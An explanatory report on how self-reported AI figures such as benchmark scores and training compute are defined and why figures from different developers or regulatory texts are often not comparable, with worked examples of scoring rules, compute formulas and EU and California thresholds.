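# Comparing self-reported AI figures: definitions and disclosure for compute and evaluation numbers

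## What makes two reported figures comparable

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish figures on how much computation went into a system, how much electricity it draws, how it scored on tests of mathematics or programming, how often testers got it to break its safety rules and, lately, how much of the company's own research it does. These figures are self-reported, meaning that they come from the organisation whose product or work they describe. Universities, government institutes and independent testers publish third-party figures for some of the same things. Readers compare such figures and conclude that one system is more capable or safer than another. That conclusion holds only if both figures measure the same thing under the same rules, and two honest organisations can easily use different rules for figures with the same name.

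Several groups depend on these comparisons. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a request for comments on draft testing guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Lawrence Chan, 2024) observes that people use the scores in release announcements to decide which laboratory is ahead, and often which product to use. Researchers need the figures to tell whether a new technique beats an old one. Regulators need them because some laws attach duties to systems above a stated amount of computation. Forecasters draw trend lines through years of published numbers, where a change of definition midway looks like a change in the pace of progress.

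### Basic terms

A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training on data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Large language models, which produce text, have billions of parameters. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Two models may split the same sentence into different tokens, so token counts from different developers are not quite in the same unit.

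A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measure an amount of work, while FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures speed. A chip that sustains 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a day (86,400 seconds) performs 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Training compute is the number of FLOP that a developer uses to make a model.

A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The ImageNet benchmark set off a revolution in the field in 2012, when a neural network soundly beat other programs at classifying images, as John Pavlus recounts in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). The harness (some sources say scaffold) is the software around a model in a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and retries. Changing the harness alone can move a score by many points.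 A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release.

### How a figure comes about

A company that reports one accuracy figure for how well its new model programs has to choose which quantity to report, because "accuracy" can mean two things. NIST's *New Report* (2026) on statistical models for AI testing distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The two estimates may be the same percentage, but their uncertainties differ because the estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which questions the test makers happened to pick. NIST notes that some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

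The company must also set a boundary, the rule for what the figure includes. For training compute, the boundary may include only the final training run or also the experiments before it. For a benchmark, the boundary determines which tasks count. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure issues. For example, a model that solved 334 of the 477 would score 70.0%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8%, if it failed the 23 missing problems, to 71.4%, if it solved them all.

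Comparable figures also need the same scoring method. Evaluators usually score programming answers by running the model's code against a suite of automatic checks. For written answers, some have a second model do the grading, and the choice of grader can shift the score. The prompt wording, the time allowed for reasoning and the "temperature" (a setting for how much randomness goes into the choice of words) must match too. Epoch AI looked at four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 graduate-level science questions, and found four different prompts and default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. In this case the differences had little effect. When Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures for one model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within chance for so short a test, and developers' own scores on GPQA-Diamond match those of independent runs.

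Once the company has its results, it has to decide which to keep and how to combine them. Some requests to a model fail for reasons unrelated to the question, such as an overloaded server. In an experiment on the companies that host models, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and scored it as a wrong answer if it still failed. For its public results page, Epoch AI almost always clears the errors before it reports a score. Both rules suit their purpose, but they give different scores.

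*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that how evaluators combine several attempts at a task changes what they measure. If a model solves a task 60% of the time and each attempt is independent, its expected mean score over three attempts is 60%. The chance that a majority of the three succeed is 64.8%, and the chance that at least one succeeds, written as pass@3 (pass@k for k attempts), is 1 − 0.4<sup>3</sup>, or 93.6%.

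Finally, rounding can change the gap between two figures. On MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions, Chan gives published scores of 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 86.8% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Rounded to whole numbers, these become 86% and 87%, and the gap grows from 0.4 points to 1 point.

### The measurand

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a word for what most of these decisions pin down. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which eight international organisations run together, maintains the common vocabulary of the field. JCGM, in the entry *measurand*, defines the term as the "quantity intended to be measured", and its specification has to include the state of the thing in question. JCGM's example is a steel rod. The measurand is the rod's length at 20 °C, but the room is at 23 °C. Steel lengthens by roughly 12 millionths per degree,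 so a one-metre rod measures about 0.036 millimetres too long, and a careful person subtracts that amount. (The entry belongs to the third edition of the vocabulary, from 2008. National standards bodies had until July 2026 to vote on a draft of the fourth, ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which keeps the term.)

The correction works because the measurer knows both the temperature and the rate of expansion. A reader of an AI figure often knows neither the conditions nor the size of their effect. Converting a score from two attempts into a score from one requires the results for each task, because no general coefficient exists.

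Careful measurement cannot make up for a loose definition. JCGM uses "definitional uncertainty" for the uncertainty that remains because a definition contains limited detail, and treats it as the practical minimum for any measurement of that measurand. *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), a paper on measurement in chip manufacturing, gives the example of "linewidth", which might mean the width of a tiny ridge at its top, at its bottom or on some average. Different instruments measure different quantities under that name, and all of their results can be correct. "Score on SWE-bench Verified" is just as loosely defined. A tighter definition would be the share of all 500 problems that a named version of a model solves on its first attempt, in a named harness, with a stated token limit.

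JCGM uses "comparable" more broadly than everyday English does. Its entry *metrological comparability of measurement results* requires two results to be for quantities of the same kind and traceable to the same reference. The distance from the Earth to the Moon is therefore comparable with the distance from Paris to London, because both are traceable to the metre. Under the entry *metrological traceability*, the reference can also be a measurement procedure or a measurement standard. An AI benchmark score has no unit like the metre, so the procedure has to serve as the reference, and a developer who changes the procedure changes the reference.

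AI testing has so far borrowed little from measurement science. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the field rarely engages with modern measurement theory and has little metrology for comparing results. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) finds that current approaches to assessing AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision.

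### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much the evaluation rules alone can change a score. A benchmark has 100 programming tasks. Developer A leaves out ten that it cannot run on its machines. It gives its model two attempts at each of the other 90 and counts a task as solved if either attempt succeeds. The model solves 72, and A publishes 80%. Developer B runs all 100 tasks with one attempt each, its model solves 70, and B publishes 70%. Each developer then also tests its model under every other combination of the two rules, which are the tasks included and the attempts allowed.

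| Tasks and attempts | Developer A's model | Developer B's model |
|---|---|---|
| 90 tasks, two attempts | 72 of 90 = 80% (published) | 72 of 90 = 80% |
| 90 tasks, one attempt | 66 of 90 = 73.3% | 66 of 90 = 73.3% |
| 100 tasks, two attempts | 77 of 100 = 77% | 77 of 100 = 77% |
| 100 tasks, one attempt | 70 of 100 = 70% | 70 of 100 = 70% (published) |

The models tie in every row. The extra attempt accounts for about seven of the ten points and the missing tasks for about three, though the exact split depends slightly on which rule one changes first. Both developers reported honestly and counted correctly, but someone who ranks the models by the published numbers still gets the ranking wrong.

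### Why two figures differ

Different definitions are only one possible cause of a gap between two reported figures. The quantities being measured may differ, the method may have introduced an error, or someone may have chosen which results to report. Several of these causes can affect the same pair of figures.

Most readers assume that a difference between two reported figures reflects a real difference between the things measured, but it takes some care to establish which things the figures describe. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model's scores with those OpenAI had published for GPT-4 in March 2023. The numbers were right, but "GPT-4" had come to mean more than one model. OpenAI was by then offering a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, which Chan found beat Claude on more than half of the benchmarks where both had scores.

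Errors of method include faults in the test setup. Epoch AI tested an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, at three levels of reasoning effort and found that the setting did not correctly reach one host, Amazon Bedrock, through the service that relayed the requests. All three levels performed the same on that host. A score from it labelled "high effort" would have been mislabelled.

Selective reporting can distort a comparison even when every figure is correct. If repeated runs of the same test have a standard deviation of two points, a developer who publishes the best of five runs gains about 2.3 points on average over one who publishes a single run. Developers can also select a favorable method. In OpenAI's 2024 announcement of GPT-4o, that model's MMLU score was obtained with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, but the rival models' scores were not. According to Chan, GPT-4o scored 88.7%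 with this prompt and 87.2% under the rivals' conditions. Its lead over Claude 3 Opus, which scored 86.8%, was therefore 1.9 points as published and 0.4 points under the same conditions. OpenAI's caption disclosed the prompting method for GPT-4o but not that the other models were tested without it. Chan argues that exaggerated claims need not come from deliberate deception and that specific claims about benchmark performance are almost always correct. That seems fair, and it means that checking each number separately will not catch the problem.

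A reader can sometimes detect a mismatch from the numbers alone. *Metrological compatibility of measurement results*, from the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), defines two results as compatible if they differ by less than a chosen multiple of the standard uncertainty of their difference. If they fail this test, either a measurement was wrong or the results may not refer to the same measurand. For a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, treated as a sample from a larger pool, the standard uncertainty is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. That gives 4.2 points for developer A, 4.6 for developer B, and 6.2 for the difference between them. With the usual multiple of two, any gap under 12.4 points passes, so 80% and 70% count as compatible even though the two developers measured different things. With ten times as many tasks, the uncertainty of the difference would fall to about two points and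 the same gap would clearly fail. Chance variation can therefore mask a difference in definitions on a small benchmark, and even when a large benchmark exposes a discrepancy, finding the cause still requires knowledge of the rules.

### Comparability, accuracy and validity

A figure can be exactly right and still useless for comparison. JCGM, in the entry *measurement accuracy*, defines accuracy as the closeness of a measured value to the true value of the measurand, and adds that accuracy in this sense is not a quantity and has no numerical value. (AI researchers use the same word for the percentage of right answers, which is better called a score.) Developer A's 80% is accurate under A's definition but misleading when compared with B's 70%. Inaccurate figures can still rank models correctly. If two developers use the same faulty scorer, and it rejects one in twenty correct answers from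 either model, true scores of 80% and 70% come out as 76% and 66.5%, which are both too low but in the right order.

Comparability is also separate from validity, which is whether a test measures what its name implies. *The Singapore Consensus* lists several ways a test can fall short. It may pick up test-taking artefacts instead of ability, its results may not carry over to real use, or it may fail to capture an abstract concept such as deception. Two scores can be accurate and comparable and still be a poor guide for a buyer. Chan cites OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a model whose extra training in following instructions lowered its benchmark scores, even though people preferred its responses.

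Comparability and validity can also conflict. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science holds that scoring criteria should always be the same across models, but it is less strict about prompts and settings. A prompt that suits one model may reveal little about what another could do, and an evaluator who wants to know a model's limits has to work to draw out its best performance, a process called elicitation. Tuning the prompt to each model therefore gives a better indication of what two models can do than using identical prompts, which shows how they respond to the same request. But the comparison then depends on equal effort having gone into both models, which is much harder for an outsider to check than the wording of a prompt.

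## Training compute: what is counted and how

Legal duties already depend on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The provider's duties then include evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower threshold, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Developers cannot measure the total directly, so they estimate it. The annex to the Commission's guidelines gives two standard formulas, one based on the chips and one on the model, and lists what to include.

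### Estimating from the chips

The hardware-based formula is

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ the time they run in seconds, $H$ their peak speed in FLOP/s and $U$ their utilisation, the share of peak speed that they achieve in use. Multiplying the first three gives the work the chips would do if they ran flat out, and $U$ scales this down to what they actually did. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

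Utilisation is the hardest of the four for an outsider to know. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts it at 20% to 60% for language models. Chips fall short of their peak because data moves through memory too slowly and some calculations have to wait for others.

The Commission's annex gives worked examples for eight unnamed models. Training Model H, a language model, took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, according to its documentation, or 1.33 × 10<sup>9</sup> chip-seconds. At a peak of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, the chips could have performed 1.32 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The Commission assumes they performed half that number, about 6.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> (the annex prints 6.5). Training Model B, an image generator, took 200,000 chip-hours on older A100s, with an assumed peak of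 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. The Commission assumes 50% for this model too, but other values are just as plausible in both cases.

| Assumed utilisation | Model H | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 4.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 40% | 5.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 8.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 50% (the annex) | 6.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 60% | 7.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

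Model H stays above the 10<sup>23</sup> line throughout, but Model B drops below it at any utilisation under about 46%. Model B's side of the line therefore depends entirely on the utilisation assumed. This is a little awkward, since the Commission uses these eight models to justify where it placed the line.

Some developers may leave out utilisation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of recommendations from an industry consortium, describes the hardware method as chip-days multiplied by the chip's peak operations. Taken literally, this formula gives 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> for Model H, twice the Commission's figure. The Forum suggests the method mainly for initially identifying models that might be near a threshold. An overestimate does little harm for that purpose but would do more in a published comparison.

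Peak speed also depends on the number format. An H100's peak is about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and roughly twice that with 8-bit numbers, though chip makers' peak ratings also depend on other conditions. If a developer trains in 8-bit and measures utilisation against the 8-bit peak, but enters the 16-bit peak in the formula, the reported total will be about half the true one.

### Estimating from the model

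The architecture-based formula needs no information about chips:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total. These two operations per parameter add up to about $2P$ operations per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which takes about $4P$ operations per token. About half of these carry the error back through the layers, and the other half calculate how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error.

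Model A in the annex has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × 3.8 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 3.3 × 10<sup>12</sup>, or 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which is below the threshold. Model C has only 600 million parameters, but its developer used 36 trillion tokens, so its estimate is 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which is above the threshold.

$D$ is the total number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats. Model G's developer trained it on a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, so $D$ is about 10 trillion. Using the dataset size instead would understate $D$ by a factor of 164.

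The formula works for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. The Commission defines $P$ as the total number of parameters but offers the formula only for "some dense" language models. Erben and colleagues extend it to mixtures of experts by counting only the active parameters. The choice between total and active parameters can change the result greatly. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model, has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for any one token. For a hypothetical training run of 10 trillion tokens, the formula would give 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with total parameters and 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> with active ones.

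Long texts cause a smaller error, because $6PD$ omits the work of comparing each token with the tokens before it, which grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> and a detailed calculation 4.06 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a difference of about 6%, according to Erben and colleagues. Only about 5% of that model's training used very long texts, of 131,000 tokens. A developer who trained mostly on such texts would need the detailed calculation. Under the annex's test, the extra work is negligible if the parameters greatly outnumber a twelfth of the tokens in the input. A twelfth of 131,000 is about 11,000, and any language model has far more parameters than that, so almost every model passes the test as written.

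The count also needs adjusting when training changes only some of the parameters. Erben and colleagues count four operations instead of six for each frozen parameter, because training still uses it to compute outputs and to pass errors back. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) uses a different rule for LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. If the trainable part is 1% of the model, the four-operation rule gives 67% of the compute of full training, and the LoRA rule gives 85%.

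### Recomputation and the gap between the formulas

The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, which take a lot of memory to store. Developers often discard them and recalculate them when needed. Recalculating all of them requires a second forward pass, which raises the compute from $6PD$ to $8PD$. The Commission and the Forum both leave out this extra $2PD$, and the Forum's reason is that recalculation saves memory without making the model more capable.

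Recomputation is easy to leave out of the $6PD$ formula, but leaving it out of the hardware formula requires care in measuring $U$. Suppose the chips run at 60% of their peak with full recomputation. Only six of every eight operations belong in the count, so the right value for $U$ is 45%. Erben and colleagues derive utilisation from tokens processed per second, which gives 45%. The annex calls for "GPU utilisation" without specifying which kind, and a provider who reads 60% from a hardware monitor will unintentionally include the recomputation.

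Erben and colleagues also compared the two formulas on 23 models for which both sets of inputs were public. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They suggest that providers report both and that regulators take the geometric mean. (The study's own annex recommends the harmonic mean instead. For two estimates a factor of 1.4 apart, the choice changes the result by little more than 1%.)

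The two methods also suit different questions. The chips' total includes everything that ran on them, so it is a good upper bound and reveals little about a model's design. But when several techniques ran on the same chips, the total cannot show how much compute each one used, and most boundaries on what to count require that breakdown.

### Three boundaries

The Commission, the Forum and California's legislators have each defined what training compute includes, and comparing their definitions requires a few terms. Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for training. A reward model scores another model's answers, and that other model learns from the scores. In distillation, a model learns from the outputs of a stronger "parent" model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. In the table, "No rule" means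 that the text doesn't cover the item.

| Item | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Counts, unless publicly accessible | No rule | No rule |
| Discarded synthetic samples | Count if others from the batch were kept; failed experiments need not | No rule | No rule |
| Abandoned branches | No rule by name; research that only teaches people lessons need not count | Do not count | No rule |
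| Training a reward model | Need not count | No rule | No rule |
| Training a distillation parent | Need not count | No rule | No rule |
| Recomputed activations | Need not count | Do not count | No rule |
| Later fine-tuning | Counts | No counting rule; only the best variant of each base model needs reporting in a set period | Counts, with reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
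| Numerical precision | All operations count equally | All operations count equally | Integer and floating-point operations count, with no weighting |
| Permitted error | 30% of the reported estimate | Approximations that together change the total by less than 5% | No rule |

The Commission's column describes "cumulative" compute, which is the quantity compared with the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. For models without systemic risk, the annex uses a narrower definition that includes only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". A developer can therefore have two correct totals for the same model under the same document.

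The Commission's most consequential choice is how it treats synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer had to generate them all to find the best 10. If the developer then publishes the data, it does not have to count any of that compute, because public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. But publishing a dataset does not change how much computation went into the model, and a developer near the threshold could publish its data to lower its total.

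Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate any synthetic data that other developers could reuse. They argue that a company's count should not be higher because it made data in-house instead of buying the same data elsewhere. They acknowledge that this is in tension with recital 111 of the AI Act, which says to include synthetic data generation. Their rule treats similar companies alike, but it omits a major way of using compute to make models more capable.

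The texts also differ on how to count compute for models built from other models. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each of which took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, into one mixture of experts. The Commission includes the compute used to produce any existing weights, which gives 10<sup>26</sup>. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest of the ten, which gives 10<sup>25</sup>, though they admit that someone could hide compute this way. The Forum would count all the resulting computation if the developer trained the parts together afterwards. It treats a chat model and a separate safety filter as two models.

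According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another developer's model becomes a provider, and so has to report, only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. Applying this rule requires a compute figure for the original model, which its developer may never have published.

The texts nearly agree on precision, and the rule is sensible for ordinary models. It is harder to apply to designs such as BitNet, which replaces most multiplications with one-bit operations that use very little energy. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in $6PD$ could fall to 0.16 for such a model. But they derive this from the energy the operations consume, so the result is not a count of operations, and a BitNet figure calculated this way would not be comparable with anyone else's.

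The two percentages in the last row measure different things. The Commission's 30% limits how far off the whole estimate may be, though providers must still use their best judgement and document their assumptions. The Forum's 5% limits how much a developer may knowingly leave out by not counting small items, such as the layers that rescale numbers inside the model.

SB 53 has the shortest definition of the three. It counts compute from the original training run and from any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer applies afterwards. Two developers in California could interpret what it leaves unspecified in opposite ways and both comply.

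### One model, several totals

A hypothetical dense model with 100 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens shows how the compute total depends on what is counted. Training it takes 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.2 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 7.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. To get some of those tokens, the developer had an earlier version of the same model generate 20 trillion synthetic tokens and kept a tenth of them. Generating tokens needs only forward passes, at $2P$ FLOP per token, so this step took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The last column applies the Commission's 30% margin to each total.

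| What counts | Total FLOP | Range at ±30% |
|---|---|---|
| Training alone (6PD) | 7.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 5.0–9.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Training and the synthetic tokens kept | 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 5.3–9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Training with full recomputation (8PD) | 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6.7–12.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Training and all the synthetic tokens | 11.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 7.8–14.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

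If the synthetic data is private, the Commission's rule gives the total in the bottom row, which puts the model over the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. If the developer publishes the data, the total falls to 7.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> and the presumption of systemic risk no longer applies. A developer who follows the Forum's brief, which has no rule on synthetic data, could also report 7.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. So could one who follows SB 53, though even the largest total in the table is only about a ninth of California's threshold. Counting everything the chips did, including recomputation and all the synthetic tokens, would give 13.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, nearly twice the smallest figure.

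The margin of error adds further uncertainty. An estimate of 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> is just low enough for its whole error range to fall below the threshold. For estimates between about 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 14.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, the true value could be on either side of the threshold, even if the estimate meets the Commission's accuracy requirement.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many trial answers, a scorer grades them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This used to be a small part of training, but it is growing. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model after the initial training, mostly to improve its reasoning. They say they would not have expected this a year earlier.

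Researchers do not agree on how to count training compute. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts $2P$ FLOPs for each token the model generates and $6P$ for each token it trains on, where $P is the model's parameter count, and it includes failed attempts at a problem. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares training methods by the compute used for updates alone, excluding generation. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* has separate terms for generation, updates and reward models, and when a learned reward model does the scoring, it adds the reward model's parameters to those of the generating model.

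The choice matters because most trial answers may never lead to an update. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model from the previous example, without the synthetic data, generates 10 trillion tokens of trial answers and is trained on a tenth of them. The updates take 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which brings the total to 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Generating the answers adds 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, for a total of 9.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. If a reward model of the same size processes every answer, another 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> brings the total to 11.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is above the European threshold.

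Counting only training updates can greatly understate the compute used to train game-playing systems. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and it searched through many possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took 5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per move and the training on that move took 10<sup>11</sup>, so a count of updates alone would miss more than 99% of the compute.

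The Commission's annex does not mention the trial answers a model writes during reinforcement learning. It generally counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute for generating private synthetic data, even samples that were discarded. Trial answers are much like such data, so the most natural reading is that generating them counts. It is less clear whether running a reward model counts, because the annex exempts only the compute for training one. The narrower definition for models without systemic risk covers compute that "directly" contributed to an update, and it is unclear whether that includes answers that led to no update. SB 53 explicitly includes reinforcement learning but does not specify which parts.

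Counting the compute used for generation seems the better rule, because otherwise a developer could move work from initial training to reinforcement learning and report a lower total for an equally capable model. Erben and colleagues reach the same conclusion for self-play, arguing that the training signal depends on the model's current state and has little use elsewhere.

The Commission does not seem to have settled the matter since. Its web page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives a publication date of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, dates guidelines on general-purpose models to 28 April 2026 in one passage and to 18 July 2026 in another. The bulletin describes the same 10<sup>23</sup> criterion, so a wrong date seems more likely than new counting rules. The Commission's AI Office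 has also answered frequently asked questions about these models. The summary in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* covers compute thresholds and modified models but does not mention reinforcement learning.

### Estimates from outside

When developers publish no total, outsiders apply the same formulas to whatever details they can find. For example, *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the information company Thomson Reuters built by further training Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The company never had more than 368 B200 chips in use, and the final training run took three weeks. With an assumed peak of 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s per chip, that run used at most 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP at 20% utilisation, or 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> at 60%. The Commission's cumulative count would also include earlier training, including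 that of the original Qwen model, which Thomson Reuters did not carry out and which probably accounts for most of the total.

For the largest models, outsiders have less information and disagree more. The Brookings Institution, a US think tank, states in an explainer that no current model passes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI, which also estimates the compute of published models, put xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. For Grok 4 to fall below California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, that estimate would have to be more than five times too high. Uncertainty about utilisation could not explain an error that large by itself, because the usual range of 20% to 60% spans only a factor of three. A different boundary for what counts as training compute, or a wrong guess about the number of chips, might explain it. Without a figure from the developer, outsiders cannot tell which organisation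 is right, or whether both are counting the same thing.

The uncertainty extends to how many models a law covers. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites an Epoch AI count of at least 201 models over the 10<sup>23</sup> threshold, with another 126 that may be over it. Erben and colleagues forecast how many would pass 10<sup>25</sup> by three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across the three dates, the lowest bound of their ranges was 25 models and the highest was 2,007.

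### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Regulators use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do. The main argument for this is that a developer can work out the compute before training starts, whereas tests of ability need a finished model. Compute also combines model size and the amount of data in one number, as the European Commission points out, so the law needs one threshold instead of two. Compute costs money, so companies that reach a high threshold can afford to comply. Third parties such as cloud providers could in principle check the total without seeing the model's design.

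Evidence also suggests that compute roughly tracks ability. Erben and colleagues cite an Epoch AI analysis of 231 language models in which larger training runs led to better next-token prediction. Compute also predicts average performance over many tasks to some extent, but it is a poor guide to performance on any single task, which is a problem for a regulator concerned about one dangerous skill.

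The proxy is weakest for gains made after the initial training. In one study that Erben and colleagues cite, extra training on high-quality synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a test of school mathematics from 45% to 68%, and used about 2% as much compute as the original training. In another case, tuning a 405-billion-parameter model on pairs of better and worse answers raised its average score from 58.2 to 61.2. This took about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, compared with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for the original training. No compute threshold would detect either change. Models can also improve after release by using more computation for each answer, which does not count as training.

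A compute threshold also captures some models that are not general-purpose. The Commission's examples include chess programs and speech transcribers that took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train but can do only one thing. The guidelines allow exceptions both above and below the threshold, and the Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy".

Critics of a fixed threshold disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Training methods keep getting more efficient, so a given ability takes less compute each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But developers have also increased the compute for notable models four- to fivefold a year, and more and more models exceed any fixed threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>, because they think regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and 10<sup>25</sup> includes older ones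 that probably pose no systemic risk. This would make the regulator's job manageable, but the threshold would not track a constant level of capability.

The Frontier Model Forum would prefer thresholds based on capabilities but accepts compute for now as one of several triggers for a closer look. This seems reasonable, because a trigger can still work when the compute figure is off by a factor of two, provided that developers near the threshold expect the closer look anyway. A claim that one model took 50% more compute than another requires more precise figures, because the treatment of synthetic data alone accounts for a larger difference than that in the example above.

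## Chips, energy and cost: peak ratings and system boundaries

Anyone who estimates training compute from the chips used needs their peak speed, but manufacturers publish several peak speeds for each chip. Figures for power, energy and cost also vary, depending on how much of the system around the chips they include.

### One chip, several speeds

NVIDIA's H100, a chip that many developers have used to train large models, is faster with shorter, less precise number formats. The table gives peak speeds for the SXM version in TFLOP/s (trillions of FLOP per second), from NVIDIA's datasheet. For the three shorter formats, the datasheet lists only speeds with sparsity. The dense column, which gives speeds without sparsity, halves those figures based on a footnote in an edition of the datasheet with rounded numbers (NVIDIA, 2024).

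| Number format | Dense | With sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit (matrix units) | 67 | no rating |
| TF32, a shortened 32-bit format | 495 | 989 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 1,979 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 3,958 |

Sparsity lets a chip skip multiplications by zero when a developer has set two of every four neighbouring parameters to zero. The sparse rating still counts the skipped operations, which is why NVIDIA (2022) labels these speeds "effective". Large training runs normally use dense arithmetic, so the sparse rating overstates the chip's peak speed for them by a factor of two.

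Two peak ratings in the table each appear twice, so a developer that reports only the number leaves the format unclear. A rating of 989 TFLOP/s could be dense 16-bit or sparse TF32, and 1,979 TFLOP/s could be sparse 16-bit or dense 8-bit. Utilisation also depends on the rating used as the denominator. A chip that sustains 400 TFLOP/s is at 40% of its dense 16-bit rating and 10% of its sparse 8-bit rating.

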